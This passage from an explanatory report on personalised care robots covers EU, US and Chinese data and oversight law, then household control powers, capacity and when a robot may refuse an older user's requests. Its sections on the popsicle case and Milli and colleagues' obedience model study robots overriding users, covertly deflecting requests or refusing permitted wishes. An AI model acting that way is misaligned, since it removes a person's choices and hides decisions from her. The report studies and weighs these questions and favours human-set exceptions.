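- how the user can access, retrieve or, where relevant, erase the data, including the technical means.

The last item requires the seller to tell buyers about erasure but doesn't give them a right to it. If nobody can erase the map of the house from the robot's memory, the Act requires the seller to say so, and Ana must rely on the GDPR for any right to have the map deleted.

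The owner may not be the person recorded. If the daughter bought the robot, she can request its data as owner, but most of the data will be about her mother, Ana. Article 4(12) then allows the company to give her Ana's personal data only if there is a valid legal basis under the GDPR and, for health data, one of the Article 9 exceptions applies. Buying the robot isn't enough to meet these conditions, so the company would usually need Ana's explicit consent before releasing her exercise scores.

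Chapter II of the Act, which contains all these duties, generally exempts products made by companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets, unless the company belongs to a larger group. Many robotics start-ups are that small. The member states also want stronger protection for trade secrets. Companies would disclose them only after both sides had adopted all necessary confidentiality measures, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

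### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act is the closest EU law comes to a general rule on overriding a machine. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions and remain aware of the tendency to over-trust automated output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely.

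Most personalisation will fall outside this rule, because the Act classifies AI in products as high-risk mainly on safety grounds. The AI must be a regulated product itself or a safety component of one, and the product must require third-party assessment. A safety component is one that is meant to prevent harm or whose failure would endanger people or property. The July 2026 amendment kept both criteria, but its recitals state that functions intended solely for user assistance, convenience or performance optimisation are not safety functions.

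The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a thermostat that learns a household's routines. It is not a safety component, because its failure normally causes only discomfort or higher bills. A robot that learns when Ana likes to hear about appointments seems similar. A robot that guides her movements is harder to rule out as a safety component. If a wrong estimate of her strength could make her fall, its failure endangers her health whatever the manufacturer intended. The draft mentions vulnerable users in a note on home appliances. But it requires real endangerment, and it would be hard to show that Ana is endangered in this sense if she gradually loses the habit of planning her day.

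The start date and the applicable law depend on the kind of robot:

- A rehabilitation robot that is a medical device requiring outside assessment comes under Article 14 from 2 August 2028. The same date applies to toys in which AI is a safety component, if they need such assessment.
- A robot that infers emotions from a person's face or voice comes under it from 2 December 2027, because the Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use.
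- A robot that counts as machinery is no longer directly subject to Article 14. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.
- A robot that only personalises reminders or conversation will usually have no Article 14 duty at all.

Under the AI Act's recitals, emotions do not include physical states such as pain or fatigue. Inferring from Ana's voice that she is sad would make a robot high-risk, but using her voice to score her fatigue would not.

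Under Regulation 2026/1744, a company that lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Someone could therefore buy a new robot in 2029 with none of the oversight functions in Article 14.

Article 14 also doesn't make Ana the overseer. The Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI, which it calls "deployers", to assign oversight to competent people, but someone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes doesn't count as a deployer. A care home operator would therefore have to appoint someone. If Ana used the robot in her own home, the manufacturer would have to build the controls, but the law wouldn't specify whether she, her daughter or her therapist should hold them.

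Some of the Act's duties already apply. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age or disability and distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition must notify the people exposed to it, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A care provider using it would have to tell both Ana and her visitors.

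### Machines that change their own behaviour

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, has rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which include robots that continue to learn after sale. It applies only to products newly placed on the market from 20 January 2027, so it won't cover robots already in people's homes.

Under the regulation, the control system of a self-evolving machine must never cause it to act beyond its defined task and movement space. The *Mähroboter* article in the Austrian newspaper Heute gives the example of a robot mower, which may learn as it works but must not start mowing the pavement. It must also be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Most machinery needs an emergency stop, and nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given a stop command.

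One clause goes beyond stopping and requires a self-evolving machine, where relevant, to communicate its planned actions to operators comprehensibly, "such as what it is going to do and why". Ana is an operator because she uses the robot. The clause belongs to the rules on ergonomics, which aim to reduce discomfort and stress, so it gives a good legal reason for the robot to announce that it is about to move behind her. It probably does not require the robot to explain why the memory exercises have become easier.

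The regulation also restricts human control. Manufacturers must prevent both the machine and its operator from changing settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard. If Ana tells the robot to ignore its distance sensor because the robot keeps stopping, it must not comply.

Software that performs safety functions must record data about its safety-related decisions, and this data must be kept for a year. Authorities can request the data to check that the machine complies, and the regulation permits no other purpose. If the log contains data about Ana, the company can refuse to delete that data during the year because the law requires the company to keep it. But the company can't use the log to personalise her exercises, and it can't cite this duty to justify keeping her conversations.

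The regulation may not cover every home robot. It excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment rules. The Commission's guide to the older Machinery Directive, which has a similar exclusion, describes household appliances as equipment for housekeeping tasks such as washing, cleaning and cooking. On that reading, a robot vacuum cleaner is excluded and Ana's exercise robot is probably covered. A stationary companion robot with few moving parts is harder to classify.

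### California and the US children's privacy rule

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so an adult's rights depend largely on the state. The California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents rights to know, correct and delete personal information. A business has 45 days to answer a request and can extend this once by another 45. The law covers companies with annual revenue above about $26.6 million, and some smaller ones that trade heavily in personal information. A start-up with a few thousand robots in people's homes could easily fall outside the law.

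California law is more explicit than EU law about inferences. Its definition of personal information includes inferences used to profile someone's preferences, behaviour or abilities. The state's attorney general confirmed in a 2022 opinion that the right to know covers inferences a business generates internally, although the business needn't reveal trade secrets such as its algorithm. But the right to delete covers only information that the business collected "from the consumer". On a literal reading, Ana could see her fatigue score and have the video it was inferred from deleted, but couldn't insist that the business delete the score itself.

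Ana could still ask for a correction. If a business rejects a correction to health information, the consumer can add a statement of up to 250 words to the record, so Ana could explain that she had a cold. California's rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, cover decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, lending and healthcare. Like Article 22, they don't cover everyday personalisation.

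The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule lets parents of children under 13 review what an online service collected from their child, have it deleted and refuse any further collection. The company may then end the child's service. Amendments with a compliance date of April 2026 added biometric identifiers such as voiceprints to the protected information and prohibited companies from keeping children's data indefinitely. The rule applies to services that are directed at children or whose operators actually know they are collecting a child's data. It would protect a child with a robot tutor, but probably not a grandchild who chats with Ana's robot, unless the company knew about it.

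### China's draft rules for human-like AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures in December 2025 for AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The measures would probably cover a companion robot but might not cover one that only gives reminders. They would require providers to let users delete their chat history and other interaction records without giving a reason. Providers would generally need separate consent to train a model on those records. Guardians could ask providers to delete a child's records.

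The draft would also require a service offering emotional companionship to provide an easy way to exit and to stop when the user asks, by button or keyword. It would bar providers from simulating an older user's relatives. These provisions come closer to Andriella and colleagues' recommendation than anything in the AI Act, because they would give users themselves the right to deletion and the power to stop the service, without having to show a safety risk. However, this is a consultation draft, and a manufacturer selling robots in China has to follow the text in force.

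### The rights applied to three kinds of data

The table applies if the manufacturer is the data controller and relies on explicit consent to process Ana's health data. "One month" is the GDPR's normal deadline, which the manufacturer can extend by two months for complex or numerous requests.

| Data | Right | Legal source | Condition | Deadline | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's video | Obtain a copy | GDPR, Article 15 | The company can identify her | One month | Privacy of others in the picture |
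| Ana's video | Obtain it as the robot's user | Data Act, Articles 3 and 4 | She owns the robot, has a contractual right to use it or receives its services | Without undue delay | Recorded content may not count; small manufacturers are exempt |
| Ana's video | Delete | GDPR, Article 17 | She withdraws consent, or another ground applies | Without undue delay; reply within one month | Legal claims, for example after a fall |
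| Fatigue score | See | GDPR, Article 15 | It relates to her | One month | Trade secrets may limit details of the method |
| Fatigue score | Correct | GDPR, Article 16 | It is inaccurate or incomplete for its purpose | Without undue delay; reply within one month | A probability may be hard to prove wrong |
| Fatigue score | Delete | GDPR, Article 17 | She withdraws consent, or another ground applies | Without undue delay; reply within one month | Legal duty to keep it, for example in a clinical file |
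| Fatigue score | See, if she lives in California | California Consumer Privacy Act | The company is large enough | 45 days, plus 45 if extended | Trade secrets |
| Neighbour's voice | Obtain a copy | GDPR, Article 15 | She helps the company find her recordings | One month | Ana's privacy |
| Neighbour's voice | Object to its use | GDPR, Article 21 | The company relies on legitimate interests | Reply within one month | Compelling grounds that override her interests |
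| Neighbour's voice | Delete | GDPR, Article 17 | Her objection succeeds, or the recording was unlawful | Without undue delay; reply within one month | Legal claims |

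## Deciding who may look, who may override, and when a robot may refuse

The law gives Ana rights against the company that made her robot, but mostly leaves open who in her household should control it. The designer has to decide this first, because every screen and voice command depends on whose instructions count. Otherwise, control depends on how the robot happens to be set up. Many connected devices give full control to whoever creates the account. Ana's daughter set up the robot, so she might be able to read her mother's memory scores, rewrite the reminders and lock her mother out of the settings, although nobody chose to give her those powers.

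Andriella and colleagues want users, caretakers and other stakeholders to be able to override a robot, but they don't specify who should have which powers. They leave open what rights bystanders should have in shared spaces, and how to protect household members from each other's access. They also accept that there may be no clearly correct answer when several people's priorities conflict. Designers therefore have to judge how to divide the powers and defend their choice.

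### Six powers in Ana's household

In the table below, pausing means temporarily stopping a behaviour or a recording, and forbidding means ruling it out until someone lifts the ban. Appointing means giving another person any of the other powers. The table assumes that Ana can make her own decisions, as people with mild cognitive impairment often can.

| Person | View | Correct | Pause | Forbid | Delete | Appoint others |
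|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Everything about herself | Preferences and habits; can dispute scores | Anything, but fall alerts only for short periods | Anything outside the agreed exceptions | Her own data | Yes, and can dismiss them |
| Daughter | Alerts about unanswered falls; more if Ana agrees | Appointments and contact details | Movement, when in the room | Nothing, but can make suggestions to Ana | Data about herself | No |
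| Therapist | Exercise results and levels | Exercise levels | The exercise programme; movement, when in the room | Unsafe exercises | Data about herself | A stand-in at her clinic, after telling Ana |
| Neighbour | Whether the robot is recording; her own recordings | Details about herself | Recording of her voice; movement, when in the room | Recognition of her face and voice | Her own recordings | No |

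Researchers in ACCOMPANY, a European project that developed a home robot for older people, studied some of these choices in 21 focus groups with 123 people in France, the Netherlands and the UK. The participants were older people, people who cared for a relative or friend, and paid carers. They discussed four stories in which an older person disagreed with others about a robot. In one, Maria's robot urges her to move about and take her medicine, and visiting health workers can see whether she does. In another, Louis falls often but won't let his robot report the falls, and he uses the robot to gamble online.

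Participants tended to put the older person's choice first unless it risked serious harm. However, the researchers wrote the stories to bring out conflicts between values they had already identified, and imagined a mentally able person living alone. The findings are a reasonable starting point for Ana's household, but they can't show what people would want after a year with a real robot.

**Viewing.** Ana can see everything about herself because she can't challenge an entry she doesn't know about. Her daughter sees much less. Participants had few objections to health professionals reading a robot's data for treatment, but they were wary of giving health information to relatives. One older participant thought that Louis's daughters-in-law should hear about the falls he didn't get up from, but nothing too personal. Ana's therapist needs the exercise results to plan the programme, but doesn't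 need to know what Ana says over coffee. She also shouldn't use the robot to check whether Ana is telling the truth about her exercises, unless Ana agrees. The ACCOMPANY researchers argued that patients with a robot should be as free to fib to their therapists as patients without one. The neighbour can see whether the robot is recording her and can ask for any recordings of herself, but not for Ana's data.

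**Correcting.** Ana can change her preferences directly, but she can dispute a score only by adding a note or asking for a new test. If she could type in a higher balance score, the robot might offer her an exercise that makes her fall. Her daughter can move an appointment, because she may know that the clinic has changed it, but she can't edit Ana's preferences. Otherwise she could change "likes to get up at nine" to "likes to get up at seven" and rearrange her mother's mornings without discussing it with her. The therapist can change exercise levels, since that is her job, and the neighbour can correct her own name.

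**Pausing.** Anyone in the room can stop the robot from moving, since a visitor in its path can't wait for permission. The daughter can't do this remotely because she can't see what she would be interrupting. Ana can also pause monitoring when she wants privacy. The ACCOMPANY researchers suggested allowing this for short, clearly defined periods, but noticed that a carer could pressure someone into switching it off to hide poor care. A pause that ends automatically limits this risk, and so does a list of past pauses that Ana can show to someone she trusts.

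A ban lasts longer than a pause, so fewer people should be able to impose one. The therapist can rule out an exercise that could injure Ana. The daughter doesn't live with the robot, so she shouldn't be able to ban its jokes even if she dislikes them. The neighbour can forbid the robot to recognise her, but she can't switch off fall detection in someone else's home. The robot can meet both needs by discarding her voice and identity while still checking whether anyone is lying on the floor.

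Ana can delete her own data, after the robot tells her what she'll lose, such as the record her therapist uses to track her progress. Her daughter, therapist and paid carers can't delete it for her, because the records may include evidence of how they treated her. Some paid carers told the ACCOMPANY researchers that they feared a robot would monitor their work. Carers should know when the robot is recording, but they shouldn't be able to erase a recording of Ana just because they appear in it. The neighbour can have recordings of herself deleted without affecting the rest of Ana's data.

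**Appointing.** Anyone who can appoint others can give them every other power, so this power stays with Ana. The therapist can name a colleague to cover for her while she's on leave, but can't bring in a new clinic. Ana also needs to be able to dismiss people without their help. If the daughter's access can only be removed through the daughter's phone, the daughter can stop Ana from removing it.

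### When capacity comes and goes

Ana's condition may worsen, or an infection may leave her confused for a week, so the designer needs a rule for when someone else may use her powers. Capacity varies with the decision and the time, so the rule shouldn't rely on a single setting that marks her as capable or incapable. At six in the evening, Ana may be able to choose between two exercises but not to judge whether a company should have her health data. England's Mental Capacity Act takes the same approach, and it doesn't allow anyone to treat a person as incapable merely because she makes an unwise choice.

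Kubota and colleagues make a related distinction for people with dementia, who may be unable to carry out a decision but can often still express what they want. For example, someone who can't find the right menu may still push the robot away. A stop function should therefore work without testing the user's mental capacity, and the robot should treat clear distress as a refusal.

A designer can choose among three arrangements for other decisions.

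**Full proxy control** gives another person all of Ana's powers. This is simple, and something close to it may be unavoidable in late dementia. But someone who gains control in a crisis tends to keep it after the crisis ends. If the daughter takes over during an infection, she may still have control months after her mother recovers. A dishonest proxy could also read private conversations or delete signs of neglect, and Kubota and colleagues note that people with dementia are already at high risk of manipulation and abuse. Even an honest proxy may choose whatever worries her least, such as constant monitoring.

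**Shared control** requires Ana and another person to agree on important changes. It stops either of them from acting alone, but it can end in deadlock and offers little protection against pressure. In one ACCOMPANY group, a paid carer said she would tell Louis that fall alerts were the "bare minimum" if he wanted continued support at home. Louis might well agree, but he would have little to bargain with. Ana might likewise accept a camera if her daughter told her the alternative was a care home.

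**Supported decision-making** leaves the decision with Ana and helps her make it. A supporter might explain the options in short sentences at a time of day when she's alert, then go over them again the next morning. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires governments to provide the support people need to exercise their legal capacity. But this approach takes time, and a supporter can steer the result. When Frank, another character in the ACCOMPANY stories, didn't want to join an online fishing forum, one participant suggested pretending to press the wrong button so that he would see it as if by chance. Supported decision-making also offers little guidance when nobody can work out what a person wants.

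Supported decision-making is the best default for Ana. Shared control makes sense for a few changes that are hard to undo, such as giving a new organisation access to her health data. A proxy should have power over named decisions only, and only until a set date, and the robot should tell Ana each time the proxy uses that power.

Ana can also plan for her bad hours. Kubota and colleagues describe three sources of consent for people with dementia: the person's own consent at the time, instructions given earlier, and a decision by a proxy. They cite a proposal to combine all three, and they recommend that a robot ask for consent repeatedly. In the morning, Ana might tell the robot to offer exercises in the evening even if she seems reluctant. If she says no that evening, the robot should stop. Her earlier instruction allows it to ask again, but is a poor reason to push a confused person through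 an exercise she is refusing.

The robot shouldn't reduce Ana's powers based on its own judgment of her capacity. The model that underestimated her after a cold could make the same mistake here, with worse consequences. Kubota and colleagues suggest that a robot's long-term observations could help clinicians assess a person's competence. They might, but scores Ana produced while trying to improve her memory could then be used to take decisions away from her. She should know this before she starts, and a clinician should make the assessment.

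### Relatives who disagree

Suppose Ana also has a son, who sees the camera his sister wants as spying. Many systems would follow the most recent instruction, so the camera would go on and off depending on who had last opened the app. A robot that learned from both of them might settle on a compromise that neither had chosen. Kubota and colleagues describe a similar conflict among a person with dementia who enjoys baking, a caregiver who doesn't want her to use the oven, and a clinician who advises against desserts. If a robot learns from all three, it is hard to say who is responsible for what it does.

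A fixed order of priority would be more predictable. Ana's present choice would come first, then her earlier instructions, then the decision of the person she appointed for that kind of question. If none of these settles the matter, the robot should keep the less intrusive setting while the family talks, unless someone is in immediate danger. It shouldn't matter who paid for the robot. ACCOMPANY participants generally accepted limits on Louis's gambling to keep him out of debt, but they didn't think relatives could restrict how he lived to protect their inheritance.

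### Children and teenagers

Children differ from Ana because their ability to decide normally grows. Adults may also disagree about how much of a child's data they should see. *Moral considerations on social robots in education* (Smakman, Vogt and Konijn, 2021) reports on focus groups about robots in primary schools, held with 118 people in the Netherlands, including 56 children, 18 teachers and 11 parents. The *Privacy* section of the HRI Value Compass, an online guide to values in robot design, summarises what such research has found about access. Parents were interested in a robot's audio or video because it could show them what happens during the school day. Teachers tended to support this in principle but wanted someone to review the data before parents saw them.

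The study included only 11 parents, so it can't show how common these views are, but it identifies a conflict. A recording of one child usually includes others, and a few seconds of an argument can mislead someone who didn't see how it started. Review helps with both problems, but it would also let a teacher hold back a recording of her own mistake. She therefore shouldn't be the only reviewer of a lesson she taught, and the school should set a deadline for answering parents.

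At home, a seven-year-old's parents can reasonably view and delete the child's results from a reading robot. The child should still be able to stop a session and know who will hear the recording. A fifteen-year-old needs more privacy. Her parents might see that she uses the robot and receive a warning if she seems to be in serious danger, but they shouldn't read what she tells it. She should know that they may be warned before she confides in the robot. The law sets some age limits for parental rights, but a designer can hand powers over to the child gradually, well before those limits.

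Some consequences of collecting a child's data appear only in adulthood. In *Designing Commercial Therapeutic Robots for Privacy Preserving Systems and Ethical Research Practices*, Sedenberg, Chuang and Mulligan (2016) imagine a seven-year-old who uses a learning robot for three years because of a reading and speech delay. A larger company later buys the manufacturer and adds his records to its profile of him. When he is 30, it uses them to advertise developmental products for his new baby. His parents could hardly have foreseen this when they agreed to reading lessons. A company that still holds such records when the child becomes an adult should ask that person whether it may keep them, and delete them if it gets no answer.

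### The popsicle case

The powers in the table do not settle whether a robot should put a user's needs ahead of her preferences when she asks for something that may harm her. Andriella and colleagues give the example of a user with diabetes who wants to eat many popsicles.

The original case, which Kubota and colleagues heard from a dementia caregiver, is more complicated. The woman had dementia and cancer as well as diabetes. She felt ill and wanted to eat only popsicles, sometimes more than ten a day. They gave her joy but upset her stomach and affected her blood sugar. Caregivers in the study suggested that a robot could "be the bad guy" and refuse her requests so that the caregiver didn't have to.

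Her dementia might have left her unable to weigh the consequences of eating the popsicles. If her cancer was advanced, comfort might have mattered more than careful control of her blood sugar. And if she was eating nothing else, refusing her the popsicles might have left her without food or fluids. A robot whose user model recorded only "diabetes" would miss most of what a good caregiver would consider.

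Kubota and colleagues discuss three ways a robot could respond. It could leave the final decision to the user, act as a supervisor that prevents dangerous behaviour, or try to influence the user by explaining, warning or changing the subject. They think full user control could harm people with dementia, but they cite a warning that robots which restrain people could lead towards "authoritarian robotics". They expect that robots, like human caregivers, will have to put health and safety first, though they regard the right behaviour as an open question.

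Changing the subject can be the hardest option to challenge, even though it looks the gentlest. The woman can complain to someone if the robot says no, but she may never realise that it's refusing her if it starts playing her favourite song each time she mentions popsicles.

### The case for refusal

There are serious reasons to let a robot or caretaker refuse. An order doesn't always express what a person wants. Someone with dementia may ask for a second dose of medicine because she has forgotten the first, and she would be horrified to learn that the robot had given it to her. Bringing the pills would also be the robot's own act, and a human carer would be expected to decline. A robot that always obeyed would be dangerous too, because a visiting child or a thief could tell it to bring the pills.

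The ACCOMPANY groups give this view some support. The predominant feeling in all of them was that the robot should call for help after a fall even if the person had told it not to. The usual compromise let Louis choose how long the robot waited and whom it called, but did not let him turn the alert off completely. One paid carer suggested an alert after he had stayed in the same spot for ten minutes.

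That support is limited. Louis can still send away the person who responds to a fall alert, but a woman who can't walk to the freezer can't get the food herself if the robot refuses to bring it. Participants worried about this dependence in Maria's story, where they thought she could become dehydrated if the robot tried to make her walk to the kitchen by refusing to fetch her a drink.

### The reply from disability rights

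Disability advocates object that "needs" are often other people's judgements about which risks are worth taking. An adult with diabetes and no cognitive impairment can eat a whole box of popsicles. Her doctor may disapprove, but nobody stops her. Advocates use the term "dignity of risk" for the idea that the freedom to make bad choices is part of living as an adult. If a robot enforces a diet only on people with a certain diagnosis, it denies them a freedom that everyone else has.

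The UN committee that monitors the disability convention goes further. It says that if a real effort fails to establish what a person wants, others should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than their own view of her best interests. In the popsicle case, they would ask how she treated her diabetes before she became ill, what she enjoys now and what she seems to want from the popsicles. Many countries still let guardians decide based on best interests. The committee's approach is hardest to apply when a person's past and present wishes conflict.

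Robots also make paternalism easier. A caregiver who says no has to face the woman and hear her reasons, and may give in, whereas a robot can refuse fifty times a day without effort. If the robot plays "the bad guy", it also hides who made the decision, so she argues with a machine instead of the person who set the rule. Andriella and colleagues warn that consistently overriding someone's preferences can make them feel controlled and erode their trust. The woman may then stop using the robot, including its safety functions.

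Philosophical work on care robots doesn't settle the matter either. In *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, Sorell and Draper (2014) give autonomy priority over a care robot's other purposes, but their framework is for frail older people who have capacity. It supports Ana's choices fairly directly, though it may not cover the woman with the popsicles.

On balance, the case for refusal outweighs the disability-rights objection for the second dose of medicine, but not for the popsicles. A double dose can cause serious harm within hours, and the person almost certainly doesn't want it. The popsicles do some harm, but they may be one of the few pleasures she has left. The robot should bring them, tell a caregiver how many she's eating, and perhaps offer smaller or sugar-free ones if her clinician agrees.

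### When disobedience helps, and when it doesn't

A robot may also disobey because its model predicts that the person would prefer something else. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out mathematically when disobeying helps. In their setup, a human gives an order at each step, and the robot can follow it or choose another action. Both act to get the human what she values, but only she knows what that is.

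The value of an action depends on its features, such as how sweet or tiring it is, and on how much the person cares about each one:

value of action *a* = θ · φ(*a*)

Here φ(*a*) lists the features and θ lists their weights. The human orders *a* with probability proportional to exp(value of *a* / β), so she chooses better actions more often than worse ones. She almost always orders the best action when β is close to zero, and her orders become close to random when β is very large.

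The robot estimates θ from her past orders and takes the action with the highest estimated value. Milli and colleagues call its average gain over simple obedience the "autonomy advantage":

Δ = E[value of the robot's action − value of the ordered action]

A robot that always obeys has a Δ of zero, so a robot can achieve a positive Δ only by sometimes disobeying. Milli and colleagues proved that an ideal robot with a correct model does at least as well on average as an obedient one, and that the ideal robot always obeys only if the human never makes a mistake.

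In an invented example, Ana picks the exercise she would really prefer nine times out of ten, and a right choice is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. An obedient robot scores 0.9 on average. A robot that knows her well enough to pick correctly 95% of the time scores 0.95, so Δ is 0.05. But if the robot doesn't know that her knee hurts, it may pick correctly only 70% of the time. Δ is then −0.2, and she would be better off with the obedient robot.

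The simulations by Milli and colleagues showed the same pattern. Robots whose models lacked features that the human cared about disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than obedient robots. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often and still did better than obedient robots.

The popsicles show how a missing feature can keep a robot from following a reasonable request. Suppose the robot can bring none, two or ten, and its model considers only the amount of sugar. Bringing none is best if the model treats sugar as bad, and bringing ten is best if it treats sugar as good. No weight on sugar makes two the single best choice, so the robot won't bring two, however often the woman asks. She may want two because they soothe her mouth without upsetting her stomach, but the model doesn't include either effect.

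Milli and colleagues also tested a safeguard. The robot obeyed the first ten orders regardless of its model's output. For each order, it checked whether a model based on that order alone would have led to the same action. A suitable model should nearly always pass this test, so frequent failures suggest that the model is missing something. In that case, the robot continues to obey. Robots with this check did better than robots without it when features were missing from the model. When no features were missing, the check did not reduce performance in the long run.

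The ideal robot's behaviour also depends on its estimate of β, which measures how erratic the person's orders are. If a developer set β high because a user had been diagnosed with dementia, the robot would give less weight to her orders and more to its initial assumptions about her, so she would find it harder to correct the robot. A simpler method, which picks the values of θ that best explain her orders without any initial assumptions, chooses the same actions even if β is wrong.

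These results come from proofs and simulations with one person whose values never change and whose mistakes are random. Ana's preferences do change, and confusion late in the day isn't random. The model also doesn't include a daughter or therapist who gives conflicting orders.

More importantly, Milli's robot disobeys only to give the human what she values. If the woman cares more about popsicles than about her blood sugar, a robot that models her correctly will bring them. The result supports refusing a second dose that someone requests by mistake, but not letting a doctor or relative overrule a preference the person really holds. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

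### Who sets the exceptions, and when

A robot can't be certain that its model includes everything a person cares about, so people should set the exceptions before the robot needs them. Andriella and colleagues recommend that domain experts, users and ethicists define these exceptions together. Such a group can set general rules, but it can't know how Ana feels about fall alerts.

Many ACCOMPANY participants resolved the conflicts in the stories by assuming that the older person had agreed to the robot's rules in advance. The researchers built on this by proposing individual agreements. The provider would explain what the robot can do, discuss it with each person, and offer a trial with the robot and perhaps one without it. The person could normally also stop particular people from receiving her data.

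An early agreement can be weak consent, though. One participant suggested that people should sign to accept a robot instead of moving into a care home, and someone facing that choice might accept terms they would otherwise refuse. People also can't know in advance how it feels to live with a robot. Ana should be able to reopen the agreement at any time, and someone should review it with her after the first month and whenever her health changes.

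The exceptions in her household could then come from three sources:

- **The manufacturer, before sale.** It sets a short list of refusals for immediate physical danger to anyone, such as driving into a person. Nobody in the household can change these.
- **Ana, at setup and at each review.** With help from a supporter and her therapist, she agrees to any personal exceptions. Each one states what triggers it, what the robot will do, whom it will call and when the exception expires.
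- **The robot, at the time.** It can ask Ana to confirm an unusual request or call someone, but it can't add a new exception.

Ana's fall alert might be one such exception. If she has been on the floor for ten minutes, the robot calls her daughter. Ana can change the delay within limits and choose a different contact, but she can't switch the alert off permanently. The robot could also refuse to bring a second dose of medicine within the period her doctor has set, and call the pharmacist or her daughter when it refuses.

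The robot could also begin with a trial period based on the safeguard that Milli and colleagues tested. For the first few weeks, it could follow Ana's instructions, apart from the agreed exceptions, and note each time its model would have chosen differently. Her therapist could review these cases with her. If there are many, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should continue to obey. The trial should restart after a serious illness or a change of medicine, because the model may no longer fit Ana.

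Sometimes nobody will answer the robot's call. If the request falls under an agreed exception, the robot should keep refusing and try the next contact. Otherwise, it should do what Ana asked.

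## Showing users what the robot records and infers

Ana can view everything the robot holds about her, but a complete copy would include months of video, sound and sensor readings. She could have all of it and still not know why her exercises became easier. The designer has to turn these records into something she can check when she wants to.

Many users initially misunderstand what a robot senses. *The Robot Privacy Paradox* (Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux, 2020) describes interviews that Lee and colleagues held in 2011 about a workplace robot called Snackbot. Most people didn't understand what types of data it collected, and they confused what it saw or heard with what it inferred. They also didn't expect it to sense anything behind it, perhaps because its humanlike shape suggested that it could only see forwards. A list of what a robot has recorded about Ana would therefore be incomplete without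 a separate list of what it has inferred, and she may need help to see the difference.

### Listing data and inferences

Even the people who build a robot may be unable to list its data from memory. Mannheim, Edan and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing personalization and privacy*, interviewed 18 developers and researchers who worked on robots for older people. One, a product manager, said his robot saved whole conversations, along with users' answers about their weight, sleep and meals. The participants together named 41 types of data, but the average participant named about six, and one named none even when the interviewer asked directly. A developer should therefore compile the inventory from the software, by going through every sensor, database, network connection and model output.

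The inventory will include some things that users hardly think of as data, such as whether they accept or reject the robot. In the interviews, this and video were the two most frequently mentioned types of data. Ana's inventory should include the record of which suggestions she accepts and when, because the robot could use that record to make suggestions when she is least likely to refuse.

One type of data can also contain many variables. Mannheim and colleagues point out that "family time" could cover the day, the hour, the length of the visit, who came and what they did. A full list might have hundreds of lines, so the first page needs to show broad groups that users can open to see the details.

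The most sensitive groups should probably come first. Riches, Koay and Holthaus, in *Classification of personal data used by personalised robot companions*, asked 102 people how concerned they would be if 13 kinds of information about them became public. The answers fell into three groups:

- Low concern: tastes in food, drink, films, music and sport.
- Medium concern: political opinions, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, education and employment history.
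- High concern: financial records, health records and calendar appointments.

A developer might easily have put the calendar under routine settings. However, the questionnaire didn't mention robots, and only three respondents were older than Generation X. The order is a reasonable default for Ana, but she should be able to change it.

The designer also has to choose between raw logs and summaries. Raw logs let an expert check exactly what happened, which matters after an accident. But Ana can't read thousands of lines of sensor data, and the logs may contain her neighbour's voice. A summary such as "You skipped four exercises last week" is easy to read, but it can leave out the most important fact. Wang and Srivastava's simulated robots, for example, recorded where a sick person kept things but not the illness. The best arrangement is a short summary that links to the dated records behind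 it, with the raw data available to download. Ana will usually read only the summary, and her therapist can check it against the records.

### Tracing an inference in both directions

An inventory becomes much more useful if each inference has links to the data that produced it and the behaviour that uses it. For Ana's robot, part of the list might look like this:

| Inference | Data behind it | Behaviour that uses it |
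|---|---|---|
| Her memory level | Exercise scores, time taken to answer | Difficulty of memory exercises |
| The hours when she tires | Speed of movement on video, exercises she stopped early | Timing of exercises |
| When she is likely to accept a suggestion | Replies to earlier reminders, who else was in the room | Timing and wording of reminders |
| That she skips exercises on Tuesdays | Exercise log, a second voice in the room | Fewer exercises offered on Tuesdays |

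The robot should save these links when it makes the inference, because if the manufacturer later updates the model, running it again may give a different result from the one that changed Ana's exercises. Each entry needs the date, the model version, the result, its confidence and the links. The therapist can then trace a suspicious week of scores to everything it affected, or trace an odd behaviour back to its cause.

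This record creates a privacy risk because it brings together information about Ana's health, habits and visitors in one place. A developer can reduce the risk by storing links to recordings instead of copies, and by tracing only the inferences that can change the robot's behaviour.

The idea is older than personalised robots. Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, has argued since the 1990s for "scrutable" user models, which people can examine to see what the model contains about them, where each item came from and how the system uses it. Kay's systems add each new piece of evidence to a list, with its source and date, instead of overwriting an old value. A separate rule works out the current value only when a program requests it.

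Ana's list for her memory level could include the poor scores from the week of her cold, the better scores from before it and a note from her therapist. One rule might average all the scores, while another might give the therapist's note priority. Anyone looking at the list could see that the low estimate depends on one bad week and that another rule would change it.

Education researchers apply the same principle in open learner models, which show students a tutoring system's estimate of what they know, often as a row of bars. In 1995, Bull, Pain and Brna presented Mr Collins, a system for teaching Portuguese. It displayed students' confidence in their knowledge next to the system's estimate, and let them argue with the system when the two differed. The robot could likewise show Ana "You think level four suits you" beside its own lower estimate.

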